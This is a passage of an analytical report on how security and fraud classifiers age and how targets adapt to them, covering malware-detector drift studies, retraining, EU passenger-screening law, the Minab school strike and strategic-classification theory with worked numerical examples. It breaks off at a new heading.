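Card fraud detection has a similar problem. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, a 2026 study of simulated card transactions, tracked which features drove a fraud model's scores over time. By one measure of distance, the pattern of influential features changed nearly five times as much for fraudulent transactions as for all transactions together. Ordinary transactions are so numerous that the overall average can stay flat while the fraud cases change. Because the data were simulated, the result is weak evidence about real fraudsters,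 but any average over a whole population can hide changes among the targets when they are rare.

### Testing on later data

Developers who have dated cases can measure a model's ageing directly by training it on the earlier cases and testing it on the later ones. The more common test splits the cases at random, so the model trains on examples from the same months as the test cases. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that "random and temporal splits answer different questions". A random split estimates how well the model would do if nothing changed after training.

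Most of the published tests concern malicious software, where dated examples are plentiful. Pendlebury and colleagues tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. On shuffled data, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

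Much of the gap comes from families of related malware. In a shuffled test, the training data probably include at least one variant of each family, which is often enough for a model to detect the others. In real use, new families appear that were not in the training data.

Averaged over the 24 test months, MaMaDroid missed 80% of malware (a recall of 20%), but 77% of its alerts were correct (its precision). Drebin missed 52%, and 75% of its alerts were correct. An operator who judged MaMaDroid by precision alone would have thought it a decent detector.

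More recent tests cover longer periods. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained several models on those from 2013 and tested them on apps from each later year. Among the models using features read directly from the app's files, the best had an F1 score of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016–17 and 0.36 on those from 2018–25. Results varied a great deal between years and did not always get worse as the time since 2013 increased.

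Kamol and colleagues also report how often a random piece of malware scores higher than a random harmless app. This fell much less than F1, from 98% in 2014 to 84% in 2018–25. The model could still rank apps fairly well, so part of the collapse in F1 probably came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. An operator could recover some of that loss by moving the threshold.

The decline is sometimes more gradual. Infected computers in a botnet often find their controller by trying web addresses that an algorithm generates, and detectors are used to distinguish these addresses from ordinary ones. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained such detectors on data from 2017–19 and tested them on each year to 2025. The miss rate of an older neural network rose from 7.0% in 2020 to 10.6% in 2025. The miss rate of their own model, which they designed to stay accurate over time, rose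 from 4.0% to 6.7%. On 83 malware families absent from the training data, however, its miss rate was 14.4%, nearly three times its overall rate.

Two further results come from developers comparing older detectors with their own. According to *MARD* (2026), the recall of DroidEvolver, an Android detector, fell from 78% in 2018 to 8% in 2021. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports a much smaller decline for EMBER, a Windows malware classifier, whose F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. Neither figure comes from a neutral source, since developers have an interest in making rivals look fragile. But the contrast fits an independent finding by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024). Their longer version of *TESSERACT* extended the Android data to 2018 and added case studies of Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced than on Android.

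Test results also depend on the starting year. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) trained classifiers on each year from 2014 to 2018 in turn and found substantially different results, an effect it calls "temporal luck". A single before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence of how fast a model will age. An agency would do better to repeat the test from several starting dates and look at the worst result as well as the average.

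### Deliberate changes and ordinary ones

Some of the changes in these tests were deliberate. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of over a million Android apps, cites SoumniBot, a trojan that tries to evade analysis by scrambling its manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Lee and colleagues found generated addresses made of pronounceable fragments. They think the makers designed the addresses to resemble names a person would choose, which is a plausible inference from how they look.

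Other changes had nothing to do with evasion. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps drifted more than malware, most of all in the structure of their code, and they attribute this to operating system updates and new development practices. Lee and colleagues saw ordinary web addresses change too, as new services and brands appeared. Their own model's false alarm rate rose from 3.3% to 9.7% in five years, more than its miss rate did. If the number of checks is fixed, the rise in false alarms alone would raise the miss rate.

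None of these studies measures the two causes separately. A data set can show that later malware differs from earlier malware, but not why, and one new version of an app may include both a trick to avoid detection and a routine update. Two methods for analysing drift can show that the meaning of a record has changed, but they cannot establish whether someone changed it on purpose. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) splits a change in performance into a part due to the base rate and a part due to concept shift. When the researchers cut the base rate to a fifth in one data stream, performance fell by 0.156, and the method attributed 0.149 of that to the base rate. In card fraud, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trains on the first 60% of transactions and tests separately for changes in P(x) and in P(y | x) across four later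 periods.

A classifier's past rate of decline is a reasonable guide to its future decline when the change would have happened without the classifier, as with a new version of Android. It is a poor guide when people are trying to evade the classifier, because their next move depends on what it catches. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate attacks on a classifier as "worst-case concept drift", and by that standard their own results show a milder kind of drift.

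These figures are also hard to apply to people, because a security agency has no list of the targets it missed. Malware researchers can count misses because their labels don't come from the detector they are testing. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out those in between. Lee and colleagues used addresses that analysts had generated from the malware's own code. Even the antivirus labels are imperfect. An app that evaded every engine would count as harmless, so the miss rates for Android malware may be too low.

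### Retraining, and waiting for labels

The quickest response to a rising miss rate is to lower the threshold, which needs no new labels. In the example, after the targets' mean has fallen to 2, lowering the threshold to 1.9 brings the miss rate back to 46% but also selects about 28,700 non-targets, 15 times as many as before. Pendlebury and colleagues got a similar effect by training Drebin on data that was 50% malware instead of 10%. This change reduced its misses over two years from 3,851 to 1,793 and increased its false alarms from 965 to 3,728.

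Retraining can do better, because new examples let the model find other features that distinguish the targets. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the latest apps, its average F1 score rose from 0.58 to 0.82, still below the 0.91 it had reached on shuffled data. This required correct labels for 71,988 apps. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, so labelling them all would take about 900 days. Labelling only the 1% of apps whose classifications were least certain took about nine days' work and raised the score to 0.71, more than half of the gain from labelling every app.

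Labelling the cases the model is least certain about misses targets who now look thoroughly ordinary. The least certain cases lie close to the boundary between the two classes, and these targets lie far from it. The model confidently misclassifies them, so this method doesn't select them for labelling.

The benefit of retraining also fades. Lee and colleagues found that detectors trained on data from 2023 had low error rates at first but got worse within a year or two. Kamol and colleagues tried a method that chose 400 apps a month for labelling and then updated the model. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 for 2014 to 0.71 for 2018–25. That was still far better than the 0.36 of the model without updates, but the two models also differ in other ways.

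All of this assumes that labels arrive promptly. Pendlebury and colleagues used no data from after 2016 because antivirus verdicts take roughly a year to settle. A bank may learn of a fraud only when the customer reads a statement. If labels take a year and an agency retrains every January, the newest cases the model is trained on are 12 months old on its first day of use and nearly 24 months old by the end of December. Suppose the targets' mean score falls steadily from 3 to 2 over those two years. After one year, the old threshold misses 66% of them, and the agency is only beginning to receive the labels that would show it.

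Missed targets may never be labelled as targets. Once the mean has fallen to 2, the 18 targets still selected are those who score above 2.9, and their average score is 3.45, compared with 3.74 among the targets caught before the change. The average in the agency's files has therefore fallen by less than a third of a point, although the average for all targets has fallen by a full point. Retraining on those files would adjust the model for a much smaller change than the one that took place. The training cases are again unrepresentative, and this problem recurs with every update.

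### Self-updating models under EU law

Letting a model update itself as results come in can shorten the delay, but European law restricts this for air passengers. The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive requires authorities to process airlines' booking data systematically, and they may compare passengers with "pre-determined criteria". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the European Commission has described the purpose of these criteria as finding people "not known to the law enforcement authorities". These people are also the most likely to be missing from any training data.

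In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the directive in a case brought by a Belgian human rights group. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) limits the directive's powers to what is strictly necessary. According to the judgment, as quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the requirement that criteria be "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. The Court also objected to the opacity of such technology.

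According to another Verfassungsblog article, the passage setting out the ban is ambiguous and may allow machine learning to set the criteria under very strict conditions. On that reading, an authority could retrain a model offline, have people review the new criteria and then put the model into use, but it could not let the model change its own criteria between reviews. Even this procedure may not be allowed if the problem is the model's opacity.

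The old model keeps missing people during a review. But a self-updating model would be open to the same feedback loop as predictive policing software, with nobody checking for it. The ruling probably reduces detection only slightly where labels take months to arrive anyway. It would reduce detection more if behaviour changed within days and trustworthy labels arrived just as fast, but that combination seems rare in passenger screening.

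### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. The strike killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150.

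The site of the Minab school was once part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that walls and separate entrances later divided the school from the compound, and a playground and sports markings were added. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the imagery was seven years old. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

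At Minab, a stale record led the military to select a school that was not a target. This was a false alarm, though headlines about a "missed" note can wrongly suggest a missed case. The published accounts do not show that a learned classifier had scored the school.

A stale record also differs from most distribution shift, in which the incoming data change while the model stays the same. At Minab, the database entry stayed the same after the real situation had changed. An alarm that compares today's inputs with the training data would therefore not have gone off, and a retrained model given that entry would have received the same wrong information. The remedy is to update the record. An outdated record can also cause missed cases, for instance if a military unit moves into a building that the database still lists as a warehouse, but the reports on Minab give no count of such errors.

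AI's role in the strike is disputed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the human analysts behind a target list compiled over decades. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while this was a fixed site chosen in advance. Albergotti argued that AI probably would not have made the mistake, because a search of public information turned up the school.

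AI has a larger role in the later account from the Pentagon investigation. Officials said some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also cited cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

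These accounts conflict less than they appear to. People failed to update the record, and nothing published shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. Officers may still have checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them. If so, Maven contributed to the strike without misclassifying anything, and no test of how accurately it recognised objects would have revealed the danger.

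## Why and how far targets adapt to a decision rule

A strategic response is a change in behaviour that people make because of the decision rule. A new motorway also changes how smugglers travel, but it would do so whether or not border police scored their cars. How far people adapt to a rule depends on what information it uses, how much effort or money a change would take and how much they want to avoid selection.

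### A game with two moves

Computer scientists usually treat such responses as a game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard version. A player called Jury first publishes a classifier. A player called Contestant sees it and may change his features before Jury classifies him. In the paper's example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books do well and starts to admit pupils on that basis, so parents can respond by filling an attic with unread books.

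Changing features x to y has a cost, c(x, y). Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he gains 2 by being accepted instead of rejected. He makes the lowest-cost change that would get him accepted if it costs less than 2, and otherwise keeps his original features. Jury succeeds when her decision matches the truth about those original features. Since she moves first and knows the costs, she can work out who will change and choose her decision rule accordingly.

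How well Jury can do depends on what it costs people to change. Sometimes each state has a price and moving between states costs the difference, as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do this unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that some sets of rules can't be learned from examples once people respond to them, even when the costs are very simple.

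These are theorems, and the experiment published with the original model was partly simulated. Hardt and colleagues used data on real review spammers from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, but modelled how the spammers would adapt. Their algorithm beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming.

### An opponent who hides

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had already described a game closer to security work in *Adversarial Classification*. They list counter-terrorism among the fields in which an adversary manipulates data to cause false negatives. Only the malicious cases change in this game. The adversary chooses the change that gets a case past the classifier with the least loss to himself, and makes it only if he gains more than he loses. A spammer, for instance, won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells his product.

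Dalvi and colleagues tested this on real emails with a simulated spammer. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, the filter missed all 481. They then built a filter to counter this, which estimated how likely it was that a spammer had produced each message by altering another one. The new filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate ones.

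This recovery rests on strong assumptions. Each side must know the other's costs and gains. The spammer must believe he is facing the ordinary filter, while the new filter is designed for a spammer who makes the best possible change. Changing a feature in two steps must never cost less than changing it directly. Finally, the training data must come from before any tampering, which is the hardest assumption to defend in security because an agency's known targets may already have been hiding when it caught them.

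The game also did not always reach a stable outcome. Over repeated rounds of the word-adding version, the words that spammers added became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them, and the words then stopped being signs of spam. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

### When selection is the bad outcome

Applicants to a school or a bank want to be selected, whereas the people a targeting classifier scores want to be left alone. This only reverses a sign in the mathematics. The much bigger difference is in what the operator learns afterwards. When a borrower games his way into a loan he can't repay, he defaults and the bank records it, but when a smuggler gets his score below the threshold, he drives on and the operator records an uneventful crossing.

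The hypothetical population of one million people shows how much adaptation can matter. Let t be the threshold, B the benefit to a target of escaping selection, and k the cost of lowering the score by one point. A target whose score s is above the threshold lowers it if

k × (s − t) < B

The largest reduction worth making is therefore B ÷ k. Suppose this is 1 for every target and the threshold is 2.9. The 18 of the 100 targets who score above 3.9 would have to lower their scores by more than is worthwhile to escape selection, so the agency selects only them. Another 36 score between 2.9 and 3.9 and lower their scores just enough to avoid selection. The remaining 46 were already below the threshold and have no reason to change their scores.

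Only the most blatant targets still reach a check, so the average score of the targets the agency catches rises from 3.74 to 4.45. In the earlier example of distribution shift, where every target's score fell by a point, that average dropped to 3.45. An agency that watches for falling scores among the people it catches would see nothing wrong here, and might even conclude that its classifier had become better at finding serious cases.

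Lowering the threshold by as much as the targets lower their scores restores the original 54 selections. The table shows what this requires if only the targets adapt.

| Largest reduction worth making | Targets selected at 2.9 | Threshold that restores 54 | Non-targets selected at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 2.9 | 1,866 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 2.4 | about 8,200 |
| 1 | 18 | 1.9 | about 28,700 |
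| 2 | 3 | 0.9 | about 184,000 |

The number of non-targets selected grows much faster than the targets' room to adapt, because each lowering of the threshold moves it into a denser part of the population. An agency that can make only 500 checks can't lower its threshold at all. Heavier penalties increase B, which makes more disguise worthwhile, although they may also deter some people from the act altogether.

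### Who pays for fewer misses

Lowering the threshold from 2.9 to 1.9 means searching 36 more targets and about 26,800 more innocent people, or roughly 750 innocent people for each extra target. Innocent travellers who dislike searches may also avoid whatever they think attracts attention. The calculation so far follows Dalvi and colleagues in assuming that innocent people don't adapt.

Suppose that everyone can lower their score by up to 1 and does so whenever it helps. At the old threshold of 2.9, the agency would then select 18 targets and 48 non-targets. Its precision would rise from 2.8% to 27%, but its miss rate would also rise, from 46% to 82%. If it lowered the threshold to 1.9, it would select 54 targets and 1,866 non-targets, the same as before anyone adapted. Another 26,800 non-targets, whose original scores were between 1.9 and 2.9, would have to give up a journey, a phone habit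 or a contact to avoid a search.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure this kind of cost in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. Their measure, the social burden, is the average cost to people who deserve the good outcome of obtaining it. They prove that the social burden must rise if an institution starts with the rule it would use if nobody adapted and makes it more accurate against strategic behaviour. The proof assumes that the cost of looking better always rises with the size of the improvement, and that looking worse has no cost. They argue that institutions should consider settings between ignoring the gaming and countering it fully. In the example, a threshold of 2.4 is one such compromise. It selects 34 targets when each target can lower their score by 1, and about 8,200 non-targets if no non-targets adapt.

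The burden is also uneven, because some innocent people have higher scores due to where they live or what work they do. If a group of non-targets has a mean score of 0.5 instead of 0, the agency selects 0.8% of them at a threshold of 2.9, against 0.2% of other non-targets. At a threshold of 1.9, the shares are 8.1% and 2.9%. The ratio between the groups shrinks, but the gap widens from 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

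Milli and colleagues prove a similar result for the burden of adapting, and illustrate it with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so the extra burden on them grew as the threshold became stricter. The scores and repayments are real data, but the researchers assumed how much of a burden it is to raise a score by one point, and did not observe anyone gaming their score.

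### Changing appearance or giving up the act

Not every response to a decision rule is a disguise. A person who drops a plan to smuggle also lowers his score, and in that case the agency has nothing left to miss. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) give the distinction a formal definition in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Gaming changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the true outcome as it was. Improvement changes the outcome itself. They measure improvement as

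I(f) = average outcome after people respond to classifier f − average outcome before

For security, the relevant outcome is whether someone is still a target. An agency that sees only scores can't calculate I(f), because a smuggler who has retired and one who has changed his routine may leave the same record.

One popular remedy is to build the classifier from features that help cause the outcome, known as causal features. The argument is that anyone who changes a feature that contributes to an attack becomes less dangerous. This argument has some merit, since a would-be attacker who gives up weapons training to lower his score will probably be less capable.

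But a classifier receives records of what people do, and records can be incomplete. If someone trains where it leaves no trace, the causal feature is unchanged but missing from the data. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) make the broader objection that choosing features on theoretical grounds amounts to assuming that the chosen ones are impossible to manipulate and the rejected ones take no effort to manipulate. Most behaviour lies between these extremes.

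Non-causal features can also encourage improvement, not only gaming. A good mark in a coding test does not make anyone a better programmer, but if studying is the easiest way to get the mark, people will study and become better programmers. Miller and colleagues prove that this can happen, using a small model in which X causes the outcome Y, Y causes Z, and the classifier uses only Z. If changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone, people change both and Y improves. Whether a rule leads to gaming or improvement therefore depends on the effort each change takes as well as on the causal structure. They also prove that designing rules that reliably bring about improvement is as hard as discovering that structure. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that methods for designing such rules have to assume part of the structure. For a crime as rare as terrorism, such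 assumptions would be difficult to check.

It is more useful to ask how easily a target could change a feature and still carry out the plan. A smuggler can easily travel on a Tuesday instead of a Friday, but he can't leave the drugs at home and still smuggle them. The spam studies rely on the same idea. In the model that Hardt and colleagues used for Apontador, removing a link to malicious software is a large loss for a spammer, because the message is pointless without it.

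Features of this second kind are often harder to observe, and leaving out the easily changed ones makes the classifier worse at detecting targets who haven't adapted. Suppose that leaving them out lowers the average target's score from 3 to 2.5, and that nobody can alter the remaining features. At the same false alarm rate, the agency would select 34 targets. With every feature included, it would select 54 if nobody adapted, but only 18 once everyone can lower their score by a point. The classifier that uses every feature would still look better in tests on past cases.

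Some facts about a person can't be changed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that models of strategic response suit continuing choices, such as whether to pay tax, and not things that have already happened, such as a criminal record. An organisation can still adapt, however, by sending someone who has no record.

### An experiment with phones in Kenya

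Björkegren and colleagues measured the costs of changing behaviour instead of assuming them. In an experiment with 1,557 people, they used a smartphone app that they had built to record how participants used their phones and pay them according to the results, imitating apps in Kenya that lend money based on phone data. To estimate the costs, the researchers offered randomly chosen participants money to change particular habits, for example to make more calls in a given week, and observed how much their behaviour changed.

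Outgoing texts and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier to manipulate than calls. Simple quantities, such as the average length of a call, were easier to manipulate than complex ones, such as how much the length varied. The researchers used these estimates to train a classifier that relied less on behaviour that was easy to manipulate. Then they promised people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, say, high earners. The adjusted classifier was more accurate than standard ones in a variety of such contests.

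This is among the best evidence that a classifier can be made to withstand deliberate adaptation, because real people were trying to beat it. But the participants played openly for modest sums, and the researchers knew the truth about each one. A security agency can't recruit a random sample of smugglers and pay them to reveal which of their habits they could most easily change. It would have to guess how hard each habit is to change, and targets with more money or more to lose might not fit the guess. Simulations by Björkegren and colleagues suggest that their method can still do better than others when some of these estimates are wrong. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies how the rule itself can make habits easier or harder to change, though its contribution is mainly theoretical.

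### Does secrecy help?

So far, targets have known the rule. Agencies try to keep it secret, which works best against overconfident targets, who think the threshold is higher than it is. Suppose that in the game the threshold is 2.9 but targets believe it is 3.0. Those who lower their scores stop just below 3.0, so the agency selects all of them and the number selected returns to 54. If targets believe the threshold is 2.8, their error helps the agency only slightly. Some who could have escaped give up, and the agency selects 21 instead of 18.

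Hardt and colleagues wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution" because information may leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) went further, arguing that secrecy can harm the institution itself. In their model, people estimate the rule from a sample of other people's features and results. The "price of opacity" is the institution's error rate when people respond to this estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule.

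A small mistake in estimating the rule can have large effects, because people who adapt tend to stop right where they think the boundary is. If their estimate is slightly off, many of them end up on the wrong side. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone affected in this way is refused, although they would have been accepted under an open rule. A bank loses good customers this way. In experiments with artificial data and a large set of loan requests, the extra error from hiding the rule, called the price of opacity, could be high, though it can also be negative.

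This argument against secrecy doesn't carry over to missed cases, because the security equivalent of a refused loan is being selected. In this model, if the rule and the difficulty of adapting to it stay fixed, keeping the rule secret can only add selections, of targets as well as innocent people. It may increase the total number of errors, but it can't increase misses. Since targets are rare, nearly all the additional people selected will be innocent.

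The effect of secrecy depends on who doesn't know the rule. In the loan data, secrecy did disproportionate harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. Similarly, an organised smuggling group can pool its members' experience, while a tourist has only his own. The worst case for the agency is that only the targets learn the rule, because they adapt and innocent people do not. To restore the 54 selections, the agency must again select 28,700 non-targets. Secrecy also leaves the agency less certain how people will respond, because it no longer knows what they think the rule is.

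In the Kenyan experiment, the performance of standard classifiers fell by 23% on average when participants learned details of the rule. The adjusted classifier's performance fell by about 8%. Secrecy therefore had some value, and more for a classifier whose designers had not allowed for adaptation. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that moving from a secret rule to a disclosed one would reduce performance by less than 8% in their setting, but that estimate is weak evidence of what a smuggler would do with the same information.

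### Letting the classifier decline to decide

An operator can also give the classifier a third option, abstention, in which it makes no decision and passes the case to someone else. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies how this affects people who game the rule. It proves that an operator who uses abstention optimally never does worse than one without it, because the operator can always choose never to abstain.

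A simple example shows how abstention can discourage gaming. Suppose people's true quality is spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 are qualified. The operator loses 1 for each wrong decision and 0.3 for each abstention. People can make themselves look better by up to 1. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 poses as qualified, and the average loss is 0.25 per person. The operator's best response is to abstain on anyone who appears to be between −1 and 1. Unqualified people would then have to reach +1 to be accepted, which isn't worth it to them, so they stop pretending. The average loss falls to 0.075. Qualified people between 0 and 1 now have to exaggerate to be accepted, so part of the burden again shifts to them.

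In this model, abstention doesn't help the operator when manipulation is easy enough, and it can increase manipulation by unqualified people. All of these results come from theorems and simulations, without data on human behaviour.

When a security classifier abstains and passes a case to an officer for a closer look, it has already selected that person, so abstention resembles a lower threshold with a lighter check. Suppose the agency fully searches everyone above 2.9 and briefly questions everyone between 1.9 and 2.9, and that only targets adapt. The 36 targets who lower their scores to avoid the search are now questioned instead. If questioning exposes half of them and the full searches are perfect, the agency finds 36 targets in all, twice as many as without the questioning, but it has to question about 26,800 innocent people. Alkarmi and colleagues assign a fixed penalty to each abstention,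 but at a busy crossing, officers who must question so many people are likely to question them less well.

Splitting a decision into stages can also make a screening system easier to pass. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sequential Strategic Screening* that passing several tests one after another never takes a person more effort than passing them all at once.

### Copying what worked for others

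Few people calculate a best response, and they are more likely to copy what worked for somebody they know. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) model this in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* using evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. In their model, lenders have low, medium or high standards. Unqualified applicants can fake their information with little effort or improve with more, and qualified applicants can leave their applications alone or put effort into strengthening them.

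In the basic model, lenders tend to become strict, which forces qualified applicants to make considerable effort. Better detection of faking reduces this burden, as does telling rejected applicants how they could genuinely improve. In one version, giving this advice leads to cycles in which lenders relax, faking spreads, lenders tighten up again, and applicants turn to improvement. Lenders who retrain faster can end up in a state where gaming by unqualified applicants prevails, so frequent retraining does not always counter adaptation, at least in the model.

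Couto and colleagues also describe 2022 work by Barsotti and others, in which people either find the best strategy for themselves or copy others. The more they copied, the less they harmed the classifier. It is uncertain whether this would hold for smugglers. Copying is slower than calculating, which gives an agency time to react, but it can also spread a single method the agency hasn't noticed through a whole network. These models also assume that lenders find out which strategies work, but an agency has much less to learn from if it never hears about the people it missed.

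### How people respond in practice

People respond to decision rules outside the laboratory too. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes, the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

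However, people do not respond as precisely as the theory assumes. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) studies how people misjudge the weight a classifier gives to each feature. Its user studies support the idea that people put too much effort into some features and too little into others. In its theoretical analysis, these mistakes can leave the operator better or worse off than if everyone responded perfectly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also cites recent evidence that people's manipulation departs substantially from the rational model.

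This probably means that some targets try to avoid selection and fail, so the fall from 54 selections to 18 may overstate the damage. It could also understate the damage, because volunteers in a user study have little reason to work hard at beating a classifier, while a smuggler who faces years in prison has a strong reason to and may have colleagues to advise him.

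## Imitation, silence and substitution as forms of disguise

A disguise changes what a system observes about a target without changing the target's aims. Different disguises can lower a score by the same amount but call for different remedies. Four forms matter for a targeting classifier: making small changes aimed at the model's weaknesses, imitating ordinary people, withdrawing from the data source, and substituting someone with an unremarkable record.

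### What the classifier receives

A small change to a record exploits a mistake in the model. The altered record would still look suspicious to a good analyst, but the model has learned the wrong score for records like it. Models trained on few cases make many such mistakes, because coincidences in the training data affect their weights.

Suppose 100 of the classifier's measurements have nothing to do with being a target, but training has given each a weight of 0.02. Together they produce only 4% of the variance in scores, so they would hardly affect a test on past cases. But a target who shifted each one by half a standard deviation would lower his score by 100 × 0.02 × 0.5, or one point. If every target did this, the threshold of 2.9 would select 18 of them instead of 54. The simulated spammer who got every message past a filter by adding harmless words exploited a similar flaw, since the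 extra words did not change what he was selling. Engineers can in principle fix this kind of error, because a model that ignored the irrelevant measurements would give the altered record its old score.

Imitation works even against a model with no flaws. The classifier receives an accurate record of ordinary behaviour, because the target really did behave that way. If targets and non-targets produce each record at the same rate, the probability that a person is a target equals the base rate whatever the record contains, and no rule based on those records can beat chance.

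Most imitation is partial. Suppose the score is the sum of nine independent measurements divided by 3, and targets average one standard deviation above non-targets on each. Targets then have the same mean score of 3 as before. If they imitate ordinary people on six of the nine measurements, their mean falls to 1 and the agency selects 3 of the 100 targets. Retraining the model to use just the other three measurements would raise that number only to 12 at the same false alarm rate, and any further improvement would require a new source of data.

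People who go silent leave the classifier with little or no data. A phone that is switched off produces no calls or locations, and a person who pays in cash leaves no bank transactions. The score then depends on how the program handles the missing data.

With substitution, the classifier receives a full and accurate record of another person. Sometimes a target uses someone else's phone or papers, and checking whose record it is can expose him. In other cases, a group gives the job to a member with an ordinary past. An identity check doesn't help there, because he is who he claims to be. He now meets the agency's definition of a target, but everything in his record dates from before he did. If such stand-ins resemble the general population, the threshold selects 0.19% of them. A group that can find out which members the system doesn't select may reduce that rate further by choosing stand-ins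 from among them.

| Disguise | What the classifier receives | Why the score is low | Targets selected out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The target's usual record | It usually isn't | 54 |
| Small change | The same record with irrelevant details altered | The model wrongly gives weight to those details | 18 |
| Imitation on six of nine measurements | A mostly ordinary record | Only three differences remain | 3 |
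| Complete withdrawal | A blank record | The program fills the gaps with averages | 0 |
| Substitution | Another person's record | That person's past is ordinary | 0.2 |

The last column shows what would happen if every target used the same disguise. The numbers follow from the assumptions and don't rank the four forms in general. A small change to a badly flawed model could hide everyone.

### Blank records

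Many learning algorithms need a number in every field, so engineers must fill in missing values. They often use the population average. In the example, a completely silent target then scores exactly 0, far below the threshold. Some engineers instead copy values from randomly chosen people, to preserve the natural spread of the data. A silent target is then selected as rarely as anyone else, 0.19% of the time. Both methods assume that a person with missing data is ordinary.

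How the program handles missing data also matters when only some of a target's measurements are missing. If six of nine are missing and the program fills them with averages, the target has about a 0.05% chance of selection. If the program scores him only on the three measurements it has, and adjusts the scale to match, his chance is 12%. Engineers may choose between these methods early on for convenience, without considering that the choice affects which targets the program misses.

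The alternative is to treat silence as suspicious. Suppose 30 of the 100 targets are silent, along with 2% of everyone else. An agency that selects all silent people gets those 30 targets and 19,998 others, so only 0.15% of the people it selects for silence are targets. But it misses about 32% of all targets, compared with 62% if it ignores silence, because the ordinary threshold catches about 38 of the 70 targets who are not silent and the 30 silent targets bring the total to about 68.

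Whether silence deserves this treatment depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a sign is among targets than among non-targets:

odds after the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Silence is 15 times as common among targets as among non-targets (30% against 2%). In the running example, the two bell curves give a corresponding ratio of e^(3s − 4.5) for a score s, which is about 67 at the threshold of 2.9. Silence is therefore weaker evidence than the lowest score at which the agency selects anyone, and about as strong as a score of 2.4. If the agency applied the same standard to silent people, it would not select them. Silence would meet that standard only if no more than about 0.45% of non-targets were silent.

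An agency would also struggle to find out that 30% of targets are silent. If it discovers targets mainly through their phones, its files will contain few targets who didn't use one, and a model trained on those files may learn that silence is a sign of innocence. Leaving incomplete records out of the training data doesn't solve this, because the model then learns nothing about silent people.

### Concealment as a signal

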